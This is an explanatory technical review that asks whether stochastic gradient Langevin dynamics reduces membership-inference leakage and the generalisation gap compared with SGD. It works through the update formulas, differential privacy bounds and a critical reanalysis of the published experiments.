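# Does stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics leak less training data and generalise better than plain SGD?

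## SGD, SGLD and how leakage is measured

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) trains machine-learning models by following the standard procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and adding fresh random noise to every weight at every step. Welling and Teh (2011) proposed it in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* as a computationally efficient way to draw samples from a probability distribution over models. They expected the noise to protect against overfitting, where a model fits its training data better than other data, but they did not discuss privacy.

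Leakage became a concern later, because a trained model can reveal which records it was trained on, and those may be medical files or credit applications. In *Characterizing Membership Privacy in Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019) reported that models trained with SGLD revealed less and overfitted less than models trained with SGD. *Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2021) also examined the link between leakage and generalisation. Such findings need to be compared with care, because papers express the noise in different units and define "leakage" in several ways.

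### From SGD to SGLD

Write w for the weights, the long list of numbers that training adjusts. The loss of the model on one record measures how badly the model does there; for a classifier it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. L(w) is the average loss over the N training records, and its gradient ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Computing that gradient over all N records at every step is expensive, so SGD estimates it from a small random sample, the mini-batch, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

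w ← w − η∇L

Here η is the step size and ∇L stands for the mini-batch estimate. SGLD adds one term:

w ← w − η∇L + √(2η/β)·ξ

The vector ξ holds an independent draw from the standard normal distribution for each weight, with new draws at every step. β is the inverse temperature, a term from physics, where Langevin dynamics describes a particle that moves downhill while molecules collide with it. A large β means a low temperature and little noise, and plain SGD has infinite β. *Statistical and Privacy Guarantees for Deep M-Regression via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Ge, Huang and Wu, 2026) uses this form of the update, with γ in place of β.

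SGLD scales its noise with the square root of the step size η so that the total noise variance over a given amount of training does not depend on η. The variances of independent noise terms add. Over a stretch of training in which the step sizes sum to 1, SGLD takes 1/η steps and each adds variance 2η/β, for a total of 2/β. With η = 0.01, for example, it takes 100 steps that each add variance 0.02/β. If the noise scaled with η instead, the variance per step would be proportional to η², and the total would approach zero as the steps got smaller.

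SGD is noisy even without injected noise, because each mini-batch gives a slightly different gradient. *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2016) describes how SGD with a constant step size approaches an optimum and then bounces around it. The update multiplies the gradient error by the step size η, so mini-batch noise is of order η per step, while the noise that SGLD injects is of order √η. *(Non-) asymptotic properties of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2015) uses this comparison to explain why the injected noise dominates at small steps. As η goes to zero, SGD becomes deterministic descent. *Stochastic Gradient and Langevin Processes* (2019) treats this loss of randomness as undesirable, citing several experiments in which error on new data rose as SGD came closer to noiseless descent. A comparison of SGLD with SGD is therefore between two noisy algorithms,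 and mini-batch noise may already help plain SGD generalise.

### Where the noise leads

SGLD does not settle on one set of weights. After a long run at small steps it keeps wandering, and it spends more time in some regions than in others. The distribution that describes this long-run behaviour is the Gibbs posterior:

p(w) ∝ prior(w) × exp(−β L(w))

The prior is a distribution over weights fixed before anyone looks at the data, typically a bell curve around zero. *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the idealised algorithm, with infinitely small steps and exact gradients, has exactly this long-run distribution if training also pulls the weights slightly towards zero in a way that matches the prior. In the exponential, β controls how strongly the distribution favours weights with lower average loss.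 Suppose the prior favours two settings of the weights equally and their average losses differ by 0.01. At β = 400 the better one is about 55 times as likely as the other, since e⁴ ≈ 55. At β = 1 it is only 1.01 times as likely, so the data hardly affect the distribution.

At the posterior temperature, β = N, the term N L(w) is the summed loss. If the loss is a negative log-probability, the factor exp(−N L(w)) equals the probability of all the training labels under the model, and the Gibbs posterior is the ordinary Bayesian posterior that Welling and Teh wanted to sample.

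Welling and Teh's version of SGLD uses step sizes that decrease towards zero. Early on, the steps are large and the mini-batch noise outweighs the injected noise, so the algorithm behaves like SGD and moves quickly towards regions of low loss. Later, the steps are small and the injected noise dominates, so the successive weights become approximate samples from the posterior. Welling and Teh showed this crossover on a toy problem with two parameters and 100 data points, where the sampled distribution closely matched the true one. They argued that the width of the posterior reflects how precisely the data can determine the weights, and that pinning the weights down any further risks overfitting. On this view, the noise acts as automatic early stopping, the practice of halting training before the model starts to overfit. They also noted that the guarantee of sampling from the posterior requires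 step sizes that shrink to zero, which has the drawback of slowing the algorithm's exploration.

Most users keep the step size constant instead. Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018), in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, analysed the usual setting, with a fixed η and β = N. The variance injected per step is then 2η/N, which falls as the dataset grows, while the variance from mini-batches of a fixed size does not. They proved that the long-run distributions of SGLD and SGD approach each other at a rate of 1/√N, and showed in a linear regression that SGLD stays a fixed distance from the true posterior. The proof covers only strongly convex losses, which have a single bowl-shaped minimum, and neural network losses are not strongly convex. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that noise at the posterior temperature has much effect on a large dataset.

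### Putting the noise on one scale

Welling and Teh, like Wu and colleagues, write the update with the loss summed over the records, a step of ε/2 and noise of variance ε. Since the summed loss is N times the average loss, this step equals a step of η = εN/2 on the average loss. The noise variance must also match, so 2η/β = ε, which gives β = 2η/ε = N. Anyone who uses Welling and Teh's 2011 formula therefore gets the posterior temperature, even without choosing a temperature explicitly.

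One of the experiments by Wu and colleagues starts with N = 400 and ε = 0.001, if their learning rate is the ε of their stated update. These values give η = 0.001 × 400 / 2 = 0.2 and β = 400. In either notation, each step adds noise with a standard deviation of √0.001, about 0.032, to each weight. Their mini-batches held 32 records, so by a formula of Welling and Teh, the variance of the mini-batch noise is 1.25v times that of the injected noise, where v is the variance of a single record's gradient in the direction where it varies most. The two variances are equal when v = 0.8.

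Some theoretical papers add noise of variance 2η to each step on the average loss, which means β = 1. Their formula looks almost identical to that of Brosse and colleagues, who add the same noise to steps on the summed loss. In the example with 400 records, the noise at β = 1 would have a standard deviation of 0.63 per step, twenty times as large as at β = 400. A theorem proved for such noise does not cover an experiment run at β = 400.

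| Form of the update | Loss | Step | Noise variance per step | η on average loss | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welling and Teh; Wu and colleagues | summed | ε/2 | ε | εN/2 | N |
| Brosse and colleagues | summed | γ | 2γ | γN | N |
| Ge and colleagues | averaged | η | 2η/γ | η | γ |
| Noise of variance 2η on the average loss | averaged | η | 2η | η | 1 |
| DP-SGD, as written by Ge and colleagues | averaged | η | 2η²/γ | η | γ/η |

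The last row covers DP-SGD, the standard variant of SGD with a formal privacy guarantee. Its noise is proportional to η, so it has no fixed temperature, and halving the step size doubles the equivalent β.

The ratio β/N lets us compare noise levels across datasets. It is 1 at the posterior temperature and infinite for SGD, and smaller values mean more noise. The ratio also matters in theory because, as Harel and colleagues note, the known bounds on how far Langevin methods overfit are informative only when β is at most on the order of N, and some of them require far more noise than that.

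### Overfitting, memorisation and membership

The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, which is measured on records not used in training. Equivalently, it is test error minus training error. A model that gets 98% of its training records right and 80% of new ones has a gap of 18 points. A model that scores 60% on both has no gap but does worse on new records. The gap can narrow because test accuracy rises or because training accuracy falls. Harel and colleagues claim only that more noise narrows the gap, and the noise may do so by lowering training accuracy, with no benefit on new data.

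The gap is an average over a whole dataset. Memorisation concerns a single record. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define it as a difference between two probabilities:

mem(i) = Pr[correct on record i, trained with i] − Pr[correct on record i, trained without i]

A photograph has a memorisation score of 0.65 if networks trained with it label it correctly 95% of the time and networks trained on the same data without it do so 30% of the time. Retraining without each record in turn would take millions of runs on a dataset of 50,000, so Feldman and Zhang trained between 2,000 and 4,000 models per dataset, each on a random 70% of the data. For every record, they compared the models trained with it to those trained without it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training examples scored 0.3 or more. Removing those examples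 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 2.6. Many of the high-scoring examples were rare but genuine cases that helped the model with similar rare cases in the test set, and Feldman and Zhang concluded that a method which reduces memorisation will also affect accuracy. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) applies a version of the with-and-without comparison to mislabelled records and finds that they have more influence on networks with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal signals.

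An outsider cannot retrain the model thousands of times, and usually just wants to know whether a particular person's record was in the training set. Trying to work this out from the trained model is called a membership inference attack. The answer can be damaging if, say, everyone in the training set had a particular disease. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines the attack as a game. Someone trains a model on n records drawn from a population, then tosses a fair coin. They give the attacker a random training record if it lands heads, or a fresh record from the population if it lands tails. The attacker can query the model and has to guess which kind of record it was. The attacker's advantage is the share of members they correctly call members minus the share of non-members they wrongly call members. It is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for perfect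 knowledge.

The threshold attack is one of the simplest membership inference attacks. Models tend to have lower loss on records they were trained on, so the attacker picks a cut-off and classifies every record with a loss below it as a training member. Suppose the losses are as follows.

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five members | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Five non-members | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.60 |

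With a cut-off of 0.25, the attacker identifies three of the five members and mislabels one of the five non-members as a member, an advantage of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. With a cut-off at the members' average loss of 0.33 (one of the cut-offs Wu and colleagues used), the attacker identifies the same three members but mislabels two non-members, so the advantage drops to 0.2.

Because the result depends on the cut-off, researchers often report the attack's area under the curve (AUC), which covers all cut-offs. It is the chance that a random member has a lower loss than a random non-member. The example has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The members with losses of 0.05 and 0.10 have lower losses than all five non-members, and the other three have lower losses than four, three and two. That makes 19 pairs out of 25, an AUC of 0.76, where guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect attack 1. An attack with a moderate AUC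 can still expose some members. In this example, a cut-off of 0.12 correctly identifies two members and mislabels no non-members.

### Differential privacy and divergence

An AUC describes one attack on one model. Differential privacy is a promise about all attacks: changing one training record may change the probability of any outcome of training by no more than a fixed factor. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, presents it as a way to put a number on the risk a person runs by appearing in a dataset. For a training algorithm A, any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record, and any set Y of possible outputs, the condition is

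Pr[A(S) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ Y]

This ε is the privacy budget, not the step size in Welling and Teh. Smaller values give stronger privacy. A common relaxation adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side. Yeom and colleagues proved that without δ, no membership attacker can have an advantage above e^ε − 1. This bound is about 0.105 when ε = 0.1. When ε = 1 it is 1.72, which is vacuous, as bounds in this subject often are, because no advantage can exceed 1.

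The guarantee requires more than noise, because noise can hide a record only if something limits how far that record can move the weights. This is usually done with gradient clipping, which shrinks any record's gradient that exceeds a maximum length down to that length.

Proofs about privacy and proofs about generalisation both need a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The most common is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q, the average of ln(p/q) over outcomes drawn from P. Loosely, it is the evidence per observation that the data come from P and not from Q. Rényi divergence extends it with an order α:

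D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln Σ p^α q^(1−α)

*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows that Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence as its order approaches 1, and that it never decreases as the order rises. At infinite order, it is the logarithm of the largest ratio p/q over all outcomes. Let P be a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and Q a fair one. The KL divergence of P from Q is 0.19, the order-2 divergence is 0.31, and the infinite-order divergence is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. Swapping the coins changes the KL divergence to 0.22, so these quantities are not distances in the ordinary sense. They also don't satisfy the triangle inequality, though *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) gives a weaker substitute that links divergences of different orders.

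Training satisfies strict differential privacy with budget ε exactly when changing one record produces an output distribution whose infinite-order divergence from the original is at most ε in both directions. Processing cannot increase a divergence, so a limit on the divergence between two distributions of weights also limits every attack that uses only those weights. For two normal distributions with the same variance σ² and means a distance Δ apart, the divergence of order α is αΔ²/(2σ²), so doubling the variance of the noise halves the divergence. Work on generalisation compares different distributions, typically that of the trained weights and a prior chosen before seeing the data. If the two are close, the weights cannot contain much information specific to the training set.

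### Three claims

The case for SGLD over SGD combines three claims: SGLD leaks less, has a smaller generalisation gap, and does not seriously reduce test accuracy. Each needs its own evidence, because one can hold while another fails. An attack's advantage or AUC can test the claim about leakage, and a differential privacy proof can support it. A model that ignores its training data leaks nothing and has no generalisation gap, but it is useless. A model with a small average gap can still expose the few records it has memorised. Whether each claim holds may also depend on β/N, so a result at one noise level may not apply at another.

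## What happened when SGLD and SGD were compared directly

Almost all the direct evidence comes from two papers with the same lead author, Bingzhe Wu. In both, the researchers trained a network with SGD and again with SGLD, then attacked the two models. The earlier study dates from 2019 and appeared at the AAAI conference in 2020. *Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* followed in 2021 with a third dataset and another kind of attack. The SGLD model leaked less than the SGD model in every comparison, but it is harder to tell how much of the difference the noise caused.

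### Credit applications and tissue images

The 2019 study used two datasets from fields where privacy matters. German Credit holds 1,000 credit applications, each labelled good or bad. Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer fully connected network on 400 of them, tested it on another 300 and held back the rest. They trained for 30 epochs (passes through the training data) with mini-batches of 32, which comes to just under 400 updates.

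The IDC dataset consists of 277,524 image patches of 50 × 50 pixels, labelled by whether they show invasive ductal carcinoma, a breast cancer. Wu and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on 39,952 of the patches and tested it on 43,420. They trained for 100 epochs with mini-batches of 128, which took about 31,000 updates.

The experiments also included several alternatives to plain SGD and SGLD. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each update. RMSprop is a variant of SGD that scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients, and pSGLD adds Langevin noise to RMSprop. A plus sign in the tables marks an ensemble, which averages the predictions of the models from the last three iterations.

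The attack was the threshold attack. Wu and colleagues measured its AUC over all cut-offs, and its accuracy when the cut-off is the average training loss, which they assumed the attacker knows. These are the results on German Credit:

| Method | Attack AUC | Attack accuracy | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.677 | 0.646 | 1.000 | 0.734 | 0.266 |
| SGD+ | 0.677 | 0.645 | 1.000 | 0.720 | 0.280 |
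| Dropout | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0.859 | 0.747 | 0.112 |
| RMSprop | 0.589 | 0.627 | 0.965 | 0.749 | 0.216 |
| SGLD | 0.536 | 0.539 | 0.811 | 0.736 | 0.075 |
| SGLD+ | 0.536 | 0.526 | 0.839 | 0.751 | 0.087 |
| pSGLD | 0.551 | 0.550 | 0.858 | 0.753 | 0.105 |
| pSGLD+ | 0.550 | 0.539 | 0.859 | 0.758 | 0.101 |

And on IDC:

| Method | Attack AUC | Attack accuracy | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
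|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.669 | 0.646 | 0.993 | 0.823 | 0.170 |
| SGD+ | 0.665 | 0.638 | 0.998 | 0.837 | 0.161 |
| Dropout | 0.662 | 0.634 | 0.994 | 0.818 | 0.176 |
| RMSprop | 0.674 | 0.652 | 0.992 | 0.818 | 0.174 |
| SGLD | 0.641 | 0.620 | 0.973 | 0.817 | 0.156 |
| SGLD+ | 0.643 | 0.617 | 0.981 | 0.825 | 0.156 |
| pSGLD | 0.652 | 0.641 | 0.982 | 0.824 | 0.158 |
| pSGLD+ | 0.648 | 0.640 | 0.987 | 0.830 | 0.157 |

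On German Credit, SGLD brought the attack close to chance and cut the gap by almost three quarters, with no loss of test accuracy. It had much less effect on IDC, where the attack's AUC fell by 0.028 and stayed far above chance.

Adding noise to RMSprop, which gives pSGLD, also lowered the AUC, from 0.589 to 0.551 on German Credit and from 0.674 to 0.652 on IDC. Dropout matched SGLD's AUC on German Credit but barely changed the AUC on IDC.

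Wu and colleagues write that ensembling SGLD models reduces leakage further. Their evidence is the attack's F1 score, which combines the share of members that the attack identifies with the share of records it labels as members that really are members. On German Credit the F1 score fell from 0.598 to 0.564, but the AUC did not change, and on IDC the AUC rose slightly. The F1 score is a poor measure of leakage here, because an attacker who labels every record a member scores 0.667 on a balanced set.

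Attack accuracy has a similar problem. Wu and colleagues ran the attack on the training and test sets, which hold 400 and 300 records for German Credit, but do not say whether they balanced the two. If they did not, calling every record a member would score 0.571, more than the attack achieved against SGLD. The AUC does not depend on the ratio of members to non-members, so it is the safest of the three measures.

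They also report that SGLD resists a shadow-model attack, but they give no figures. In this attack, which Shokri and colleagues introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), the attacker trains imitations of the target model on similar data. Since the attacker knows which records went into the imitations, they can train a second model to recognise from a model's outputs whether a record was in its training data.

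### Why the gap narrowed

SGLD fitted the training data less closely than SGD on both German Credit and IDC, but it did not predict new records noticeably better on either. On German Credit, training accuracy fell from 1.000 with SGD to 0.811 with SGLD, and test accuracy rose by 0.002, which narrowed the gap between them by 0.191. On IDC, training accuracy fell by 0.020 and test accuracy fell by 0.006.

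On German Credit, a method can also fit the training data much less closely and lose little test accuracy. Of the 1,000 applicants, 700 have good credit, so a rule that approves everyone is right about 70% of the time. The SGD and SGLD networks beat it by only three or four points, or about ten of the 300 test records. Leino and Fredrikson, in *Stolen Memories* (2019), trained networks with SGD on smaller samples of the same data. Averaged over ten random splits, their networks reached an accuracy of 0.937 on the training records and 0.701 on the test records, no better than approving everyone. The IDC results are a more demanding test of whether SGLD preserves accuracy, because the SGD network scored 0.823 there, compared with 0.733 for a rule that calls every test patch healthy.

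The results for leakage and for the generalisation gap are not fully independent. Both datasets have only two labels, so a network classifies a record correctly when it gives the right label a probability above one half, which means a loss below ln 2, or about 0.69. An attacker who calls a record a member when its loss is below 0.69 therefore picks exactly the records the network classifies correctly. The share of members they catch is the training accuracy, and the share of non-members they wrongly accuse is the test accuracy. The attacker's advantage is the difference between these two shares, so it equals the generalisation gap.

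With equal numbers of members and non-members, this attack's accuracy is (1 + gap)/2. The table compares this value with the attack accuracy Wu and colleagues measured.

| | Accuracy implied by the gap | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit, SGD | 0.633 | 0.646 |
| German Credit, SGLD | 0.538 | 0.539 |
| IDC, SGD | 0.585 | 0.646 |
| IDC, SGLD | 0.578 | 0.620 |

On German Credit, the gap accounts for nearly all of the measured leakage, so the drop in leakage is almost the same finding as the drop in the gap. On IDC, the losses gave the attack more information than the gap alone would. SGLD lowered the attack's measured accuracy by 0.026, while the change in the gap implies a drop of only 0.007. The IDC result is therefore better evidence that SGLD affects leakage separately from the gap, even though the effect is smaller.

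### Chance, and other differences between the runs

A test accuracy of 0.734 on 300 records has a standard error of √(0.734 × 0.266 / 300), about 0.025. The eight test accuracies on German Credit all lie between 0.720 and 0.758, so the differences among them could easily be chance, including the apparent improvement from SGLD and any small loss.

The AUC on German Credit has a standard error of about 0.02, by a standard approximation that treats records as independent. The drop of 0.141 from SGD to SGLD is four to five times the standard error of the difference, so the choice of records is unlikely to explain it. SGLD's AUC of 0.536 is less than two standard errors from the 0.5 expected from guessing, and is statistically indistinguishable from dropout's 0.527. The IDC datasets are about a hundred times larger, and the same approximation gives a standard error of about 0.002, much less than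 the drop of 0.028. The true error is larger, however, because patches from the same tissue sample resemble one another.

These calculations account for the choice of records but not for the randomness of training. Two SGD runs from different random starting weights can produce models that leak different amounts, and *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) shows that randomness also affects the results of the attacks. Wu and colleagues report no random seeds, repeated runs or measure of spread, but their figures may still be averages. An accuracy of 0.734 on 300 records would mean 220.2 correct answers, and 0.811 on 400 would mean 324.4. Neither is a whole number, which suggests that they either averaged several runs or used set sizes other than those stated.

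Repeating the runs would not establish what caused the difference, because SGLD added a Gaussian prior with variance 1.0 on the weights as well as noise. *Differentially Private Bayesian Neural Networks on Accuracy, Privacy and Reliability* (2021) explains that a Gaussian prior has the same effect as weight decay, a common regulariser that pulls every weight towards zero. Wu and colleagues do not say whether the SGD runs used weight decay.

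With the stated prior variance of 1, this pull shrinks every weight by a fraction ε/2 at each update, where ε is the step size in Wu and colleagues' formula. At their initial step size on German Credit, that is 0.05% per update. The total depends on the schedule, but they first say that the learning rate halves every few epochs and later that the step size was constant. Over the whole run on German Credit, a weight that received no other gradient would shrink by about 6% under the halving schedule and 18% under the constant one. On IDC, it would shrink by about 45% and 79%. Weight decay is therefore unlikely to explain much of the German Credit result, but it could explain part of the IDC result.

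The noise level is also uncertain. Wu and colleagues' formula implies β/N = 1 on both datasets, and they tried no other level. On IDC, the formula also implies an initial step size of about 2 on the average loss, about twenty times a common choice for ResNet-18, so their code may not have followed the printed formula exactly. It is also unclear whether the learning rate for SGD multiplies the summed or the averaged loss. If SGD and SGLD moved at different speeds, part of the difference between their results is due to speed rather than noise.

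If the formula is right, the noise added to each weight at the first step has a standard deviation of 0.010 on IDC, about a third of its value on German Credit. The weaker result on the larger dataset fits Brosse and colleagues' theoretical finding that SGLD at the posterior temperature behaves more and more like SGD as N grows. This is only weak support for the finding, because the two experiments also differ in network, data type and training length.

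The most important missing comparison is with SGD stopped earlier in training. On German Credit, the methods with lower training accuracy generally leaked less. SGD fitted every training record and had an AUC of 0.677, RMSprop had a training accuracy of 0.965 and an AUC of 0.589, and the methods with training accuracies below 0.86 all had AUCs of 0.551 or less. An SGD run stopped at a training accuracy of 0.81 might have leaked as little as SGLD.

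*Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* (2026) reports that the attack AUC against an ordinary network rose with longer training, from 0.578 after 20 epochs to 0.782 after 120. Wu and colleagues did not include a baseline that stopped early, so their results don't show whether the benefit is specific to Langevin noise or comes from fitting the training data less closely.

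### Census records

The 2021 paper reports results on three datasets, but only one is new. On the other two, German Credit and IDC, its figures for SGD, Dropout and SGLD match those in the 2019 paper to three decimal places. The match is expected on IDC, where both papers describe a threshold attack. On German Credit, however, the 2021 paper describes a shadow-model attack. Yeom and colleagues found that their threshold attack comes close to the accuracy of shadow models, but exact agreement for all three methods is implausible. The 2021 paper most likely reprints the 2019 threshold results under the wrong description, so they do not count as a second test.

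The text and the table are also inconsistent on IDC. According to the text, SGLD had better model accuracy than SGD, but the table gives 0.817 for SGLD and 0.823 for SGD.

The new dataset, UCI Adult, comes from the US census. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers trained a small network, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, on 22,792 records for 100 epochs. They tested it on 16,281 records and used another 9,769 to build the shadow-model attack.

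| Method | Attack accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.999 | 0.849 | 0.018 |
| Dropout | 0.891 | 0.834 | 0.005 |
| SGLD | 0.609 | 0.847 | 0.010 |

This is the largest reduction in leakage in either paper, and the least credible. An attack accuracy of 0.999 means that the attacker could identify nearly every training record, even though the model's training and test accuracy differ by less than two points. A model with such a small gap can still leak, but this much leakage would be extraordinary. With the 99 input features that Leino and Fredrikson list for Adult, the network would have about 3,750 weights, or one for every six training records. Its output would have to distinguish almost all of those records from unseen ones, and that output amounts to a single number, because the probabilities of the two labels always add up to 1.

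Shokri and colleagues got a very different result when they attacked a model trained on the same data. The model came from a commercial Google service and was trained on 10,000 records. Its accuracy was 0.848 on the training data and 0.842 on the test data. Of the records that their attack classified as members of the training set, 50.3% were members, which is no better than guessing. They thought this was probably because the model had hardly overfitted and because a classifier with two labels gives the attacker only one signal. Both reasons also apply to the 2021 experiment.

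An error in the evaluation could explain the 0.999. The UCI archive distributes Adult as a training file of 32,561 records and a test file of 16,281. The 2021 paper's training and validation sets add up to exactly 32,561, so all members came from one file and all test records from the other. If the code processed the two files differently, the attack could have learned to tell the files apart. This is only a guess, and it does not readily explain why the attack did so much worse against SGLD. The results for Dropout are also strange, since it had the smallest gap of the three yet leaked far more than SGLD.

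The figure for SGLD, 0.609, is hard to interpret too. If the attack was tested on all the training and test records, calling every record a member would score 0.583, which is only slightly lower. The gap between training and test accuracy narrowed because training accuracy fell from 0.867 to 0.857, while test accuracy hardly changed.

The noise level behind these results is unknown. The paper reports an initial learning rate of 0.1 for SGD on Adult but none for SGLD. Its theoretical part uses β = 1, but a network that had settled at β = 1 could not be expected to predict income with 85% accuracy. The experiment probably used the 2019 formula, in which β = N, and in that case the paper's theorem does not apply to it.

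A final experiment on Adult tested a different kind of leak, in transfer learning, where a model uses data from one group to improve its predictions for another. One party held the records of people from the United States, the other held the rest, and the two exchanged the network's internal features during training. The attacker tried to infer race from these features, a property attack that had an accuracy of 0.777 with SGD and 0.686 with SGLD. The model's own accuracy was 0.846 with SGD and 0.850 with SGLD.

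This result is in the same direction as the membership results, but the paper doesn't report how accurate guessing would be. About 85% of the people in Adult are recorded as white, so an attacker who always guessed white would beat both figures unless the researchers balanced the test by race. The experiment also doesn't directly measure membership leakage, since a model can reveal facts about a group without revealing who was in its training set.

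### Tests since 2021

A search of arXiv found no replication of either paper, and no other study from 2022 to 2026 that ran the same membership inference attack on models trained with SGLD and SGD. Relevant work may exist elsewhere. *Langevin Unlearning* (2024) studies a closely related method, which uses noisy gradient descent to remove the influence of chosen records from a trained model. The paper conjectures that this noise also defends neural networks against membership inference, but leaves the experiment to future work.

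Some later studies compared the accuracy of SGLD and SGD. The most careful was by Ge and colleagues, who repeated each experiment 20 times and applied the same gradient clipping to both methods. They used records of 1,925 patients from an HIV trial and 3,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. On the trial data, the prediction error was 0.7491 without noise and 0.7464 at β/N ≈ 6.2. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 97.5% without noise to 97.3% at β/N ≈ 16 and 97.1% at β/N ≈ 9.7. Wu and colleagues used stronger noise than any of these, at β/N = 1. Ge and colleagues calculated a formal privacy guarantee for each noise level but did not attack any of the models, so their results cannot confirm the drop in AUC.

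Other studies ran membership attacks but used different kinds of randomness. *Who's Afraid of Thomas Bayes?* (Galinkin, 2021) compared ordinary networks with approximately Bayesian ones, which used heavy dropout instead of Langevin noise. The Bayesian networks were more vulnerable to a shadow-model attack in all four pairings of network and dataset. The attack's average accuracy rose from 63.2% to 69.1% on MNIST and from 65.5% to 72.0% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

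Galinkin's explanation is that a Bayesian network assigns much higher confidence to records it was trained on than to others, which helps the attacker. The study has weaknesses, including untuned networks and no reported repeats. It still counts against the idea that a model leaks less simply because it is approximately Bayesian. It does not directly contradict Wu and colleagues, because heavy dropout and SGLD approximate the Bayesian posterior in different ways.

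The 2026 study of input masking tested several noise levels, which neither of Wu's papers did. Its networks multiplied their inputs by random Gaussian values during training, with κ setting the strength of the noise. After 120 epochs, the attack AUC was 0.782 without noise, 0.692 at κ = 0.5, 0.585 at κ = 1.2 and 0.543 at κ = 1.8. More noise reduced leakage but also made the networks somewhat less useful. A similar test of SGLD would show whether its reduction in leakage depends on β/N, which this experiment can't show because it applied noise to the inputs rather than the weights.

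The AUCs of Wu and colleagues may also understate how much an SGD model reveals to someone who has a copy of it, because their threshold attack uses only the model's loss. Earlier theory held that an attacker who sees only the loss can do as well as one who sees the weights. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (2024) points out that this result assumes weights distributed as in a Bayesian posterior, which SGLD with shrinking steps can provide and ordinary SGD does not. The paper proves that the best attack on models trained with SGD needs the weights. The benefit of SGLD against an attacker who has the weights could therefore be larger than Wu and colleagues' tables suggest. However, their SGLD runs were short and may not have come close to the posterior, so the AUCs may also understate what the SGLD models reveal.

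## How noise hides one training record

Noise hides a record when the noise is large compared with the change the record makes to the weights. For one SGLD step, both quantities have simple formulas, and their ratio limits how much the step can reveal about the record. Adding up these limits over all the steps gives a limit for the whole training run. That limit depends on the length of each record's gradient, which plain SGLD does not control.

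### One step

Suppose two training sets of N records differ in a single record, and SGLD takes one step on each from the same weights. Suppose also, for now, that each step uses all N records. The two sets share N − 1 gradients, and each gradient counts for 1/N of the average. If no record's gradient is longer than G, the two averages differ by at most 2G/N. They differ by exactly this much when the two differing records have gradients of length G in opposite directions. The step multiplies this difference by η, so the means of the two updates are at most 2ηG/N apart. A prior or weight decay doesn't change this distance because it moves both means equally.

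The noise has a standard deviation of √(2η/β) in every direction. Dividing the shift by the noise gives the separation of the step:

(2ηG/N) / √(2η/β) = (G/N)·√(2ηβ)

Because the noise is the same in all directions, an observer learns only from the direction of the line through the two means. However many weights the network has, the observer must decide whether one number came from a normal distribution centred at 0 or one centred at the separation, both with variance 1. With N = β = 400, η = 0.2 and G = 1, the separation is 0.032, and the best possible guess is right 50.6% of the time.

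Plain SGD has infinite β, so the separation is infinite. An observer who knew every other record could calculate both possible updates and see which one occurred. Mini-batches add randomness to SGD, but no guaranteed amount, because the gradients in different batches may happen to agree.

Gaussian noise never gives strict differential privacy, the version without δ. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) explains this using the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of an outcome. This logarithm is normally distributed, with a mean of half the squared separation and a variance equal to the squared separation. Large values are rare but have no upper limit, so a guarantee needs a small δ to cover them.

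### Adding up the steps

SGLD draws new noise at every step, so an observer who sees all the intermediate weights gets a fresh clue each time. Separations combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle: steps with separations of 0.3 and 0.4 together give 0.5. The squares add, and the total separation μ after a whole run is at most

μ² = 2G²β·Ση / N²

where Ση is the sum of the step sizes. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, turned this number into a definition of privacy. An algorithm meets it if finding out whether a person is in the data is at least as hard as telling two normal distributions with variance 1 and means μ apart from a single draw. They also proved a central limit theorem: when many algorithms each reveal very little, their combined guarantee approaches this Gaussian form, even if the individual guarantees have another shape. *Deep Learning with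 Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) applies the theorem to neural networks, whose training usually takes tens of thousands of steps.

Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The best attack's accuracy is Φ(μ/2) when members and non-members are equally likely, and its AUC is Φ(μ/√2). At μ = 1 the accuracy is 69% and the AUC is 0.76, and at μ = 3 they are 93% and 0.98.

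The sum Ση grows with every step. *Differential Privacy Guarantees for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2022) describes the similar growth in DP-SGD as a strong limitation. The limit on what an attacker can learn may be lower if the attacker sees only the final weights.

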